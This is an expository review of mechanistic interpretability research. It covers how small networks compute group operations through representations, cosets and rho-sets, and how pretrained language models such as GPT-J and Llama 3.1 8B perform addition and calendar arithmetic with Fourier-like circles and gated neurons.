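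The waves follow the group operation, not the usual order of the numbers. For a prime p, the numbers from 1 to p − 1 also form a cyclic group under multiplication. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents: 3 × 5 = 3¹ × 3⁵ = 3⁶ = 1. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this mixture is an artefact of using the waves for addition. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the embedding of a transformer trained on multiplication consists of a few clean frequencies.

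## What networks trained on other groups show

All the networks in the previous section learned cyclic groups, for which "irreducible representation" and "Fourier feature" are two names for the same thing. Over the complex numbers, every irreducible representation of C_p is one-dimensional. It sends a to the single number e^(2πika/p), whose real and imaginary parts are the cosine and sine in a Fourier plane. (The rotating planes described earlier are irreducible only if the coordinates have to be real.)

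The two descriptions differ for groups in which the order of multiplication matters. Multiplying numbers in either order gives the same result, so a one-dimensional representation gives ab and ba the same value, and waves of this kind cannot distinguish the two products. A network that learns such a group needs something else, and matrices are the obvious candidate, but researchers disagree about whether networks multiply them.

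### The six symmetries of a triangle

Place an equilateral triangle with its centre at the origin and corners 1, 2 and 3 at 0°, 120° and 240°. Six symmetries map it to itself: the identity, the rotations by 120° and 240°, and three reflections, each of which leaves one corner in place. Let r be the rotation by 120° and s the reflection that fixes corner 1. As matrices, they are

ρ(r) = [[−0.5, −0.866], [0.866, −0.5]] and ρ(s) = [[1, 0], [0, −1]].

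Products run from right to left, so rs means "reflect, then rotate". The two orders give different matrices:

ρ(r)ρ(s) = [[−0.5, 0.866], [0.866, 0.5]],

ρ(s)ρ(r) = [[−0.5, −0.866], [−0.866, 0.5]].

The first carries corner 1 to corner 2, and the second carries it to corner 3.

This group has three irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1 and 2. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every symmetry. The sign representation assigns 1 to the identity and the rotations, and −1 to the reflections. The third consists of the 2×2 matrices above. It is irreducible even over the complex numbers, because r preserves only the lines spanned by (1, i) and (1, −i), and s swaps them.

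The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the two-dimensional representation, it is 2 for the identity, −1 for the two rotations and 0 for all three reflections. So rs and sr have the same trace, as ρ(ab) and ρ(ba) do in every representation. A network that kept only the traces of products would therefore lose the order of the inputs.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose an algorithm for any finite group, which they call group composition via representations. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the MLP multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and the output weights give each candidate c the score

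tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹).

The trace of a length-preserving matrix is at most its dimension, and only the identity matrix reaches this maximum. The correct answer, c = ab, therefore has the highest score, and no other answer ties with it if each element has a different matrix. For cyclic groups, the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

In the triangle group, when a = r and b = s, the right answer, rs, scores 2, the identity and the two rotations score 0, and the other two reflections score −1. Adding the scores from the sign representation changes these values to 3, −1 and 0 respectively, so the right answer's lead over the next-highest score grows from 2 to 3. The scores still depend on the order of the inputs because the trace comes only after the comparison with c.

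Chughtai and colleagues tested the proposal mainly on S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Their network has a separate embedding for each input and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. It trains on some of the 14,400 possible input pairs and is tested on the rest. For example, the 40% training share used in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) leaves 8,640 pairs for testing.

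S₅ has seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The trained network used two of them, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation. The sign is 1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. In the standard representation, permutations rearrange the five coordinates of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero.

The traces of these two representations account for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Each embedding could use 120 dimensions but uses only 17: sixteen for the entries of the 4×4 matrices and one for the sign. A change of basis recovers the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

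In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounts for only 11% of the variation, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) account for 77%. But the network's answer depends on ρ(ab). When Chughtai and colleagues removed the directions for the standard ρ(ab), the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not change the loss.

The representations learned varied between runs. Over 50 random seeds on S₅, networks most often learned the sign and standard representations, less often the other four-dimensional one and the two five-dimensional ones, and never the six-dimensional one. Most runs used two representations, but some used more. Chughtai and colleagues also trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. They found terms in ρ(ab) in every run, and the transformers used fewer representations than the MLPs despite having more parameters.

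Dimension alone doesn't explain the preferences. The second four-dimensional representation is the standard one multiplied by the sign. Networks learned it less often than the standard one, even though it performs better for the same total size of weights.

The recovered matrices do give an equivariance result, at least within the directions for ρ(ab). There, the fixed matrix ρ(g) carries the activation for any product ab to the activation for gab. To count as a learned action in the mechanistic sense, the network would also have to produce ρ(ab) by applying ρ(a) to ρ(b). Chughtai and colleagues attribute this step to the ReLU neurons but work it out only for one-dimensional representations. For signs, two neurons suffice, because

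1 − |ρ(a) − ρ(b)| = ρ(a)ρ(b)

whenever both values are 1 or −1. Four-dimensional matrices have no such shortcut.

### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ and concluded that, apart from the signs, the networks do not multiply matrices. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are subsets that form groups under the same rule, and cosets, which are shifted copies of subgroups. If H is a subgroup, the left coset gH contains every product gh with h in H, and the right coset Hg contains every product hg.

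In the triangle group, the identity and s form the subgroup that leaves corner 1 in place. Multiplying both on the left by r gives the coset {r, rs}, which contains exactly the symmetries that carry corner 1 to corner 2. In S₅, each left coset of the subgroup that fixes object 5 contains all the permutations that send 5 to a particular object. Each right coset of the subgroup that fixes object 1 contains all the permutations that send a particular object to 1.

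One of their example neurons combines these two classifications to test whether ab sends 5 to 1. It gives the objects 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The left embedding contributes the value of the object that a sends to 1. The right embedding contributes the negative of the value of the object that b sends 5 to. Since b acts first, the two contributions sum to zero exactly when ab sends 5 to 1.

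Suppose a sends 3 to 1, so the left contribution is 0. If b sends 5 to 3, the sum is 0 and the neuron correctly stays off. If b sends 5 to 4, the sum is 2 and the neuron is active. If b sends 5 to 2, the sum is −2, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with reversed signs to detect this case. The output weights then give higher scores to permutations that do not send 5 to 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of objects, and together they identify every permutation.

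Neurons in the trained networks fit this description closely. For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅, or all 1,455 of S₆, for the one whose cosets best predicted the neuron's input. They then divided the sum of the variances within the cosets by the total variance. In 228 networks, this ratio was below 1 for more than 99% of the neurons, and for most of those it was below 10⁻⁶. Deleting the neurons with ratios of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅.

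They also changed the networks in ways for which the coset account makes a prediction.

| Change to the S₅ networks | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the left one only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

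The last change is the most striking because the network improves with an activation function it never had in training. The coset account leads us to expect this, since the absolute value of the sum is zero when the product passes the test and positive otherwise, so each neuron separates the two cases exactly. Stander and colleagues argue that an account based on matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect the improvement.

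The coset account also explains why the logits resemble traces. Each test that both ab and c pass corresponds to an object that both send to the same place. The number of these objects equals the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the trace of the 5×5 permutation matrix of abc⁻¹. This trace is one more than the trace in the standard representation. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the scores that Chughtai and colleagues predicted, up to a constant that doesn't affect the answer, so we can't tell the two algorithms apart from the logits alone.

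A coset network resembles a group action in that its embeddings encode parts of how the group acts on the five objects, such as where b sends 5. A network that used the action to find where ab sends 5 would represent the object b(5) and then apply a to it. The coset neuron instead looks up one value for each input and checks whether the two values match. To support the claim that a network learned the action, an experiment would have to find the intermediate object b(5) and show that changing a moves it correctly.

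### Where the two accounts meet

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups of researchers had described the same neurons. Both descriptions lacked a finite set of vectors that the representation permutes, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set. For the two-dimensional representation of the triangle group, the three corners p₁, p₂ and p₃ form a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S₅, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

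Each neuron in their circuit belongs to a pair of vectors pᵢ and pⱼ, and all the neurons share a direction u. The score for candidate c is

F(c) = −Σᵢⱼ (pᵢ · ρ(c)pⱼ) ReLU(pᵢ · ρ(a)u − u · ρ(b)pⱼ).

The terms inside the ReLU are entries of representation matrices in suitable coordinates, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They are also constant on cosets. The term pᵢ · ρ(a)u is the position along u of the corner that a sends to corner i, and u · ρ(b)pⱼ is the position along u of the corner that b sends corner j to. The two are equal when ab sends corner j to corner i. The same is true in the coset neuron, whose values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are positions along u.

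The triangle is small enough to check the formula by hand. We choose u so that the corners have positions 1, 0 and −1, and write c = agb, so that g is the identity for the right answer. The formula then gives the scores below, and the last column shows the scores from the trace.

| g | Circuit score | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 2 |
| Swap corners 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap corners 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
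| Swap corners 1 and 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Either rotation | −1 | −1 |

The circuit finds the right answer without computing a trace. Its scores average 0 over the three reflections and −1 over the two rotations, the same as the trace scores. So the logits of such a network would correlate strongly with the trace even though individual scores differ.

The circuit also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. It needs one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in a ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for its product with the sign representation has ten vectors and needs 100. Among the irreducible representations of S₅, the smaller a representation's smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learned it.

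The score F(c) of a candidate answer c depends on a, b and c only through g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹. Multiplying a on the left by a group element h therefore moves the score of each candidate c to hc, and multiplying b on the right by h moves it to ch. If this equivariance holds, the group acts on the whole list of scores. This is a stronger condition than perfect accuracy, which only requires the top answer to move from ab to hab and does not constrain the scores of the wrong answers.

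Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. Because of the symmetry, the program needs only one pair of inputs to compute the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network. It then bounds how far the real logits can be from the idealised ones. The real network must give the right answer for every pair where this bound is smaller than the lead.

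They applied the program to 100 networks trained on S₅, all of which were nearly perfect when checked pair by pair. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. It proved nothing for roughly half of the networks. In many of these, u varied within a circuit or some pairs of vectors were missing, so the formula did not describe them. A similar program based on cosets alone proved nothing for any network.

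This last result is weak evidence against the coset account, because a bound can fail just because it is too conservative. The interventions of Stander and colleagues are not decisive either, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset account could not describe and got results in the same direction. The proofs are the most convincing evidence, but they cover fewer than half of the networks.

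Even where the proofs succeed, they establish only that the scores are equivariant, not that the network computes them by applying group elements. The neurons take the difference of two numbers from the embedding tables, and nothing in the circuit applies ρ(a) to a vector for b.

### Two groups with the same traces

In an informal experiment in 2026, a researcher compared cosets with irreducible representations on two groups with 104 elements each, the dihedral group (the symmetries of a regular 52-sided polygon) and the dicyclic group. The irreducible representations of the two groups have the same traces, so any difference between networks trained on the two groups must come from something other than the traces. The dihedral group has 53 subgroups of order two, while the dicyclic group has only one.

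The same transformer learned both groups for 105 random seeds. Knowing the coset of the product added nothing beyond what the network's main irreducible representations already provided. The full matrices of these representations explained slightly more of the logits than their traces did, by 6.3 percentage points for the dihedral group and 3.8 for the dicyclic group. The researcher had predicted the opposite order and could not explain the result.

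The experiment provides limited evidence about cosets. It tested only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide, but the coset neurons for S₅ mostly use subgroups that are not normal. The reflections that distinguish the dihedral group also generate subgroups that are not normal. If Wu and colleagues are right that one neuron can fit both descriptions, cosets may not add any information. The measurements were also correlational, so they could show at most that matrix structure is present. Evidence for an action would require changing the matrix for one input and finding the predicted change in the product.

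### What training provably finds

Theory can explain why irreducible representations appear. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of neurons with squared inputs from cyclic groups to all finite groups. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for each input and one for the output, with one weight per group element. A Fourier transform for groups turns each list into one matrix per irreducible representation. The transform loses no information, because the squares of the representations' dimensions add up to the number of group elements. He and colleagues check this for a group of 21 elements, where 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 21.

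They prove that, for almost every random start, each neuron keeps only one non-trivial irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The surviving matrices have rank one, which means that each is the product of a column and a row. The output matrix is also a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. For a representation by real orthogonal matrices, the weights then have the form

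p · ρ(a)u for the first input, u · ρ(b)q for the second, p · ρ(c)q for the output,

up to positive factors. Apart from signs, these are the weights that Wu and colleagues found, including the shared direction u. But nothing in the theorem requires p and q to belong to a ρ-set, so it accounts for the irreducible representations and not for the cosets.

The formula also shows how a layer could multiply matrices although no neuron does. Squaring the sum of the two inputs produces the mixed term 2(p · ρ(a)u)(u · ρ(b)q). Take d neurons with the same p and q, where d is the dimension of the representation, and let u run through d perpendicular unit vectors. The mixed terms add up to

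2Σₖ (p · ρ(a)uₖ)(uₖ · ρ(b)q) = 2p · ρ(a)ρ(b)q = 2p · ρ(ab)q.

This is the row-by-column rule for multiplying matrices, with one neuron for each term of the sum. The unmixed squares cancel if every neuron has a partner with −q in place of q. A network like this would perform the middle step that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. But in the ReLU networks that Wu and colleagues explained, u is the same throughout a circuit, so the circuit doesn't sum over directions in this way.

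No one has proven that training produces the required spread of directions for groups in which the order of multiplication matters. The proof by He and colleagues that training leads to an even spread and perfect accuracy covers only commutative groups whose non-trivial irreducible representations all differ from their complex conjugates, such as cyclic groups with an odd number of elements. For other groups, their theorem about the loss assumes perfect accuracy, although their network for the 21-element group did reach it.

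The other assumptions are strong too. As in the cyclic case, the network trains on the complete table. Training first adjusts the directions of the weight lists, with their lengths fixed, and only later the overall scale. The convergence proof uses an approximate loss that is accurate while the logits are small. He and colleagues bound the difference between training on this loss and training on the true loss, but only over a finite time, whereas convergence concerns unlimited time.

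The theory also leaves open which representations a network will learn. In this setting, networks tend to learn representations of higher dimension because these start with a larger share of the random weights. However, the ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues never learned the largest representation of S₅. Those networks use a different activation function and limit the weights differently, and the number of neurons that a circuit needs may matter more in them. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory to products of more than two elements and to other polynomial activation functions, but assumes that the initial weights are close to zero.

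An experiment could distinguish matrix multiplication from comparison by feeding the network the average of the embeddings for two elements b and b′. Matrix multiplication is linear in each factor, so a network that multiplies should produce the average of ρ(ab) and ρ(ab′). If b sends 5 to 2 and b′ sends 5 to 4, the coset neuron described above would instead respond as it does to an element that sends 5 to 3, because the contributions of b and b′, −2 and 2, average to that element's contribution of 0.

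## How pretrained language models add numbers and months

A pretrained language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and its activations serve many other purposes, but it could still use the same methods as the small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add with a form of the Clock, the algorithm that adds the two numbers' angles. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. They analysed GPT-J most closely because its MLPs have a simpler design than Llama's.

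### A Clock in GPT-J

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, when GPT-J computes a + b, it first places a and b on helices at their own tokens. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then combine them at that token into the helix point for a + b, and the MLPs of layers 19 to 27 turn this point into scores for the possible answers.

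Interventions support the copying step. After Kantamneni and Tegmark changed a number in the prompt, restoring the original outputs of 20 attention heads raised the original answer's logit 83.9% as much as restoring all 448 did. They then replaced these 20 heads' outputs with fitted helices, using only the helices for a and b in eleven heads, only the helix for a + b in five, and all three in four. The fitted helices kept almost 80% of the effect of the real outputs.

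Interventions also show that the last token holds a helix for the sum. At some layers, replacing its activation with a fitted helix for a + b, which has only nine coordinates, worked better than replacing it with 27 principal components. From layer 14 to layer 18, the MLPs' outputs fit this helix increasingly well and influence the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of their influence goes directly to the logits. This pattern is the basis for dividing the MLPs into those that build the helix and those that read it.

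How the first group of MLPs builds the representation of a + b has only been inferred. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and found that GPT-J could still solve 80% of the prompts with all other neurons fixed at their averages. They modeled the input to each neuron's nonlinearity as a sum of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about 75% of the performance. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 respond mainly to a and b, and later neurons mainly to a + b, so it is fairly clear what enters and leaves the first group. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this group uses the angle-sum identities to compute a + b from a and b, but they could not isolate this computation.

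That missing step distinguishes a Clock from its rivals. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the helix for a + b as compelling evidence for the Clock because they regard computing it as the central part of the algorithm. But a Pizza network also ends up with the angle of the sum, and so would a network that had memorised every case. The fits to the neurons don't show which algorithm the model uses either. The fitted form is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. McCracken and colleagues found simple neurons of the same form in small networks, and it suits the Pizza at least as well as the Clock.

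The case is weaker still for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b fits the last token less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs can multiply two signals directly.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with it representing numbers on several circles. Of its wrong numerical answers to sums, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high. If the model were failing to carry, answers that are ten too low would be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but a statistical test found no such link. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the last step, which produces the logits. The logits rise and fall with period 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly, and a general bias towards smaller numbers favours the lower one.

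### Rules of thumb and parallel paths

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, came to a very different conclusion after studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argue that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers, rather than with a general algorithm or memorised sums. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons are active when one of the inputs lies in a certain range, or when both inputs are odd. For 226 − 68, the answer 158 gets the highest logit because it satisfies several rules at once, although no single neuron picks it out.

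Nikankin and colleagues used interventions to identify the important neurons. In the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for correct arithmetic. For each of the four operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons are important for that operation alone. The researchers matched a neuron with a rule if the prompts that activate the neuron most and the prompts that the rule covers overlapped by more than 60%. They found a rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

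Describing a neuron only by its strongest responses can make a smooth wave look like a rule. Suppose a neuron follows cos(2π(n − 4)/10), where n is the sum. Its value is 1 when n ends in 4, 0.81 when n ends in 3 or 5, and at most 0.31 for all other endings. A researcher using this method would record the rule "the sum ends in 3, 4 or 5". Similarly, a wave of period 100 that peaks at 50 exceeds half its maximum for sums from 34 to 66, which looks like a rule about size. Many of the heuristics could therefore be Fourier features described in another way.

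But some of these neurons probably do not follow a single wave of period 100. That wave also peaks at 150, so a neuron that follows it would respond again from 134 to 166. If the neuron for results between 150 and 180 followed a wave of this period, it should also respond between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. To respond in only one band, a neuron would need a longer wave, a combination of several waves, or the linear coordinate. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Nikankin and colleagues show neurons in Llama 3 8B with patterns unlike those in their own GPT-J results.

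Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe something between these two accounts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trace how interpretable features influence one another and find that the model adds along parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that determines its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate between 88 and 97 and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. The last-digit path resembles a lookup table. One of its features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and favours answers ending in 5.

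This split matches the one between the long and short periods of a helix. The lookup feature is harder to reconcile with a rotation. A neuron that follows a wave in a + b responds equally to 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, because both sums end in 5, whereas an entry in a lookup table responds only to its own pair. However, methods for finding sparse features tend to cut smooth shapes into pieces, as the sparse autoencoders did with the weekday circle, so the table may be partly a product of the method.

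So the three accounts can agree on what individual neurons respond to. They differ on whether the neurons' contributions combine so that adding 1 always rotates the output by the same angle, or whether the model learned each rule separately, in which case one rule may fail without the others. Testing this requires examining the combined output that a group of neurons writes to the residual stream.

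### Six months after August

Calendar questions make it easier to tell possible algorithms apart because their intermediate results differ. If the question is which month comes six months after August, a rotation goes directly to February, whereas ordinary addition first gives 8 + 6 = 14. Feucht and colleagues found this intermediate 14 inside Llama 3.1 8B.

The model's accuracy already suggests this. Feucht and colleagues asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with durations of up to two full cycles. They numbered months from January = 1 and weekdays from Monday = 1, and left hours unchanged.

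| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Sum beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

On a circle, "four months after January" and "four months after November" require the same 120° turn. Llama is much less accurate when the answer falls in the next year, so it must represent the months as a sequence that starts in January and ends in December.

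Interchange interventions at the last token show where the model combines the starting month with the number of months to add. Feucht and colleagues trained separate causal subspaces for these two inputs and the answer, after every attention and MLP step. The number of months reaches the last token at layer 15, and the starting month is there before layer 18's MLP. Just before this MLP, exchanging the starting month has the predicted effect in 93.4% of tests, and exchanging the number of months does in 97.5%. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month is about 80 percentage points lower, while exchanging the answer now works in 85.2% of tests. An eight-dimensional subspace is enough for each variable.

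Weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6 + 8 =" all show the same change at the same MLP. But for plain sums, swapping a single input before the MLP works only 62% to 64% of the time, so the two numbers are harder to separate there.

If layer 18 rotated the month circle, that circle should be present at the last token around the same layer. Probes find it at the month's own token throughout the network, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This is limited evidence against a rotation at layer 18, because the probes searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most and could have missed a circle in other directions. In Mistral, the answer circle appeared only after Engels and colleagues removed the variation due to the inputs.

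### Exchanging sums and months

Copying activations between different tasks gives much better evidence. Feucht and colleagues combined the causal subspaces for the answers to calendar questions and plain sums, then copied the part of the activation in this combined subspace from one kind of prompt to the other.

Copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February, the month that 14 stands for. At layer 18, this works about as often as Llama answers ordinary questions about months correctly. For weekdays and hours, it works at least 40% of the time. The later layers can therefore convert a number from a plain sum to a month.

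Copying an activation in the other direction, from a month prompt into a plain sum, shows what the model computed for the month. When the activation comes from "six months after August", the answer to the plain sum changes to 14, or sometimes 114. Across all month prompts, the answer is the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it is never a month. Prompts with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produce different numbers. On a month circle, 3 and 15 would be the same point, so the activation at layer 18 must contain more than a position on that circle.

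When Llama gets a month problem wrong, it has evidently often added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "twenty months after October", which Llama gets wrong. October is month 10, so the correct total is 30. In 63% of the exchanges from prompts that Llama gets wrong, the plain sum's answer was the correct total.

Fourier features would also explain the extra hundred. Feucht and colleagues found only periods that divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. They suggest that Llama does not need to represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the totals are small.

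The weekday results are less consistent. Monday has no obvious number, and exchanges with plain sums work best if Monday counts as 5. In a later experiment, the best choice was Saturday = 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Circles of base 10

To find out how the model represents these totals, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums for every period up to 150. They could reliably recover only periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Without further training, the same probes also show orderly circles for the totals in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

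Goodfire's own account of this work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, explains the addition as several small sums done in parallel. On the circle of period 5, for example, 6 and 8 leave remainders 1 and 3, which add up to 4, the remainder of 14. The table gives the angles on all the circles and includes period 12 for comparison.

| Period | 6 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
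| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 36° |
| 50 | 43.2° | 57.6° | 100.8° | 14.4° |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 7.2° |
| 12 (month circle) | 180° | 240° | 60° | 60° |

In each row, the angles for 6 and 8 add up to the angle for 14, ignoring full turns. The month circle gives 14 and 2 the same angle. Of the circles that Llama uses at layer 18, only the one with period 2 does so, and none of them turns by the calendar's 30° when one month is added.

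Feucht and colleagues used the probes to change the model's answer. They set the angles at layer 18 to those of a target total and left everything outside these planes unchanged. Averaged over prompts, the answer moved to the target's month, day or hour. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and the results varied between prompts, from good for "seven months after January" to poor for "three months after January". Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

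In an informal replication in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin (2026) found that the target month scored highest 79% of the time with an amplification of five, compared with 66% with an amplification of ten. However, steering with enlarged circles shows only that the later layers can read these angles, not that the angles determine the answer at their normal strength.

Removing the circles would be a more direct test, but Yudin's results are inconsistent. In one experiment, deleting the twelve probe directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy on weekdays only from 69% to 67%. In another, with newly trained probes at the same layer, accuracy fell to about 25%. He also reports that new probes could find similar waves after the first twelve directions were deleted. If that is right, the six circles are one copy among several, and changing only that copy would require a strong intervention to outweigh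 the others.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18's MLP that write the sum. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed output vector to the residual stream. They selected the neurons whose output vectors have at least 40% of their length in the causal subspace for the sum. For plain addition, 28 neurons passed this threshold, about 0.2% of the MLP. Every neuron that passed for a calendar task was among these 28, except one in the hours task.

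They tested the group by zeroing its activations, by zeroing all other neurons in the same MLP, and by reversing the signs of the group's activations. The calendar rows cover durations up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons removed | Only these 28 kept in the MLP | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% |
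| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks, but all the other layers remained intact, so the result does not show that these neurons are enough for addition on their own. The drop from 95% to 86% occurs mostly when both numbers are large, so the selection probably misses some neurons with long periods. The much larger number of neurons in the study by Nikankin and colleagues is compatible with this result, because that study covered all the middle and late layers, numbers up to 1,000 and four operations.

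The neurons fall into groups, and each group's activity repeats with one of the six periods. A group's output vectors lie in the Fourier plane of the same period. Output vectors from different groups are perpendicular, so the sum on one circle does not affect the sum on another.

Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. For an activation h, a neuron with gate vector g, up vector u and output vector d adds

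SiLU(g · h) (u · h) d,

where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x. If g reads one input and u the other, the neuron multiplies information about the two. GPT-J has no such built-in product and would have to create one with an ordinary nonlinearity.

In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read one input with the gate vector and the other with the up vector. For example, one neuron with period 5 has a large gate value when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and a large up value when the number of hours leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, such as 6 or 11. The other 11 neurons read both inputs with both vectors. In plain addition, all 28 neurons read both inputs with both vectors, which agrees with the finding that the two inputs are harder to exchange separately in that task.

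The neurons compute the sum together. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, which lies at 144° on the circle of period 5. Each neuron in the group for that circle contributes a vector in the plane. The neuron's activation determines the vector's length, and a negative activation reverses its direction. These vectors add up to one that points to roughly 144°. At the same time, the other groups produce the angles for 22 on their own circles.

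### A rotation or a list of cases

A gated layer could carry out the Clock exactly. Two neurons with opposite gate vectors, the same up vector and opposite output vectors together add (g · h)(u · h)d, an exact product, because SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x. The angle-sum identities contain four products, so eight neurons can rotate one circle. A standard algebraic trick reduces the four products to three, so six neurons are enough. Feucht and colleagues found six neurons of period 5, but that count isn't enough to conclude that they form such pairs.

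A layer could also divide the inputs into cases. The neuron that responds to a starting hour with remainder 0 and a duration with remainder 1 looks like an entry in a table, and its output vector should favour totals with remainder 1. A complete table has 25 entries for period 5 and 100 for period 10. Six neurons are too few to cover the period 5 table with one entry each, so their responses must be broad and overlap.

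The formula for a gated neuron suggests that the truth lies in between. Write h_a for the part of the activation that encodes the starting hour and h_b for the part that encodes the duration, and take only the neurons whose gate reads h_a and whose up vector reads h_b. Their combined output is

M(a)h_b, with M(a) = Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢ · h_a) dᵢuᵢᵀ.

For a given starting hour, this computation applies a fixed matrix to the vector for the duration. The gates determine which terms of the matrix are active, so the neurons handle the starting hour through overlapping cases but are linear in the duration. This reverses the roles of point and group element in "August plus six", because the starting value selects the matrix and the duration is the vector it multiplies.

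If M(a)h_b lay at the right place on the circle for every duration, M(a) would have to act as a rotation in that plane, because a linear map of a plane is determined by where it sends two independent vectors. Feucht and colleagues kept the duration fixed, varied the starting hour, and plotted the combined output of the six neurons of period 5. Its angle roughly followed the sum modulo 5. One could calculate M(a) from the weights and check how close it is to a rotation, but this would not cover neurons that read both inputs with both vectors, as all of them do in plain addition.

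The two neurons with period 2 seem to detect particular combinations of even and odd inputs. One responds when one number is even and the other is odd, and the other neuron responds only when both numbers are even. Two odd numbers also have an even sum, so a neuron that tracked the sum's position on the circle would respond the same way to two odd numbers as to two even ones. Both neurons still clearly affect the answer, since setting just these two to zero moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

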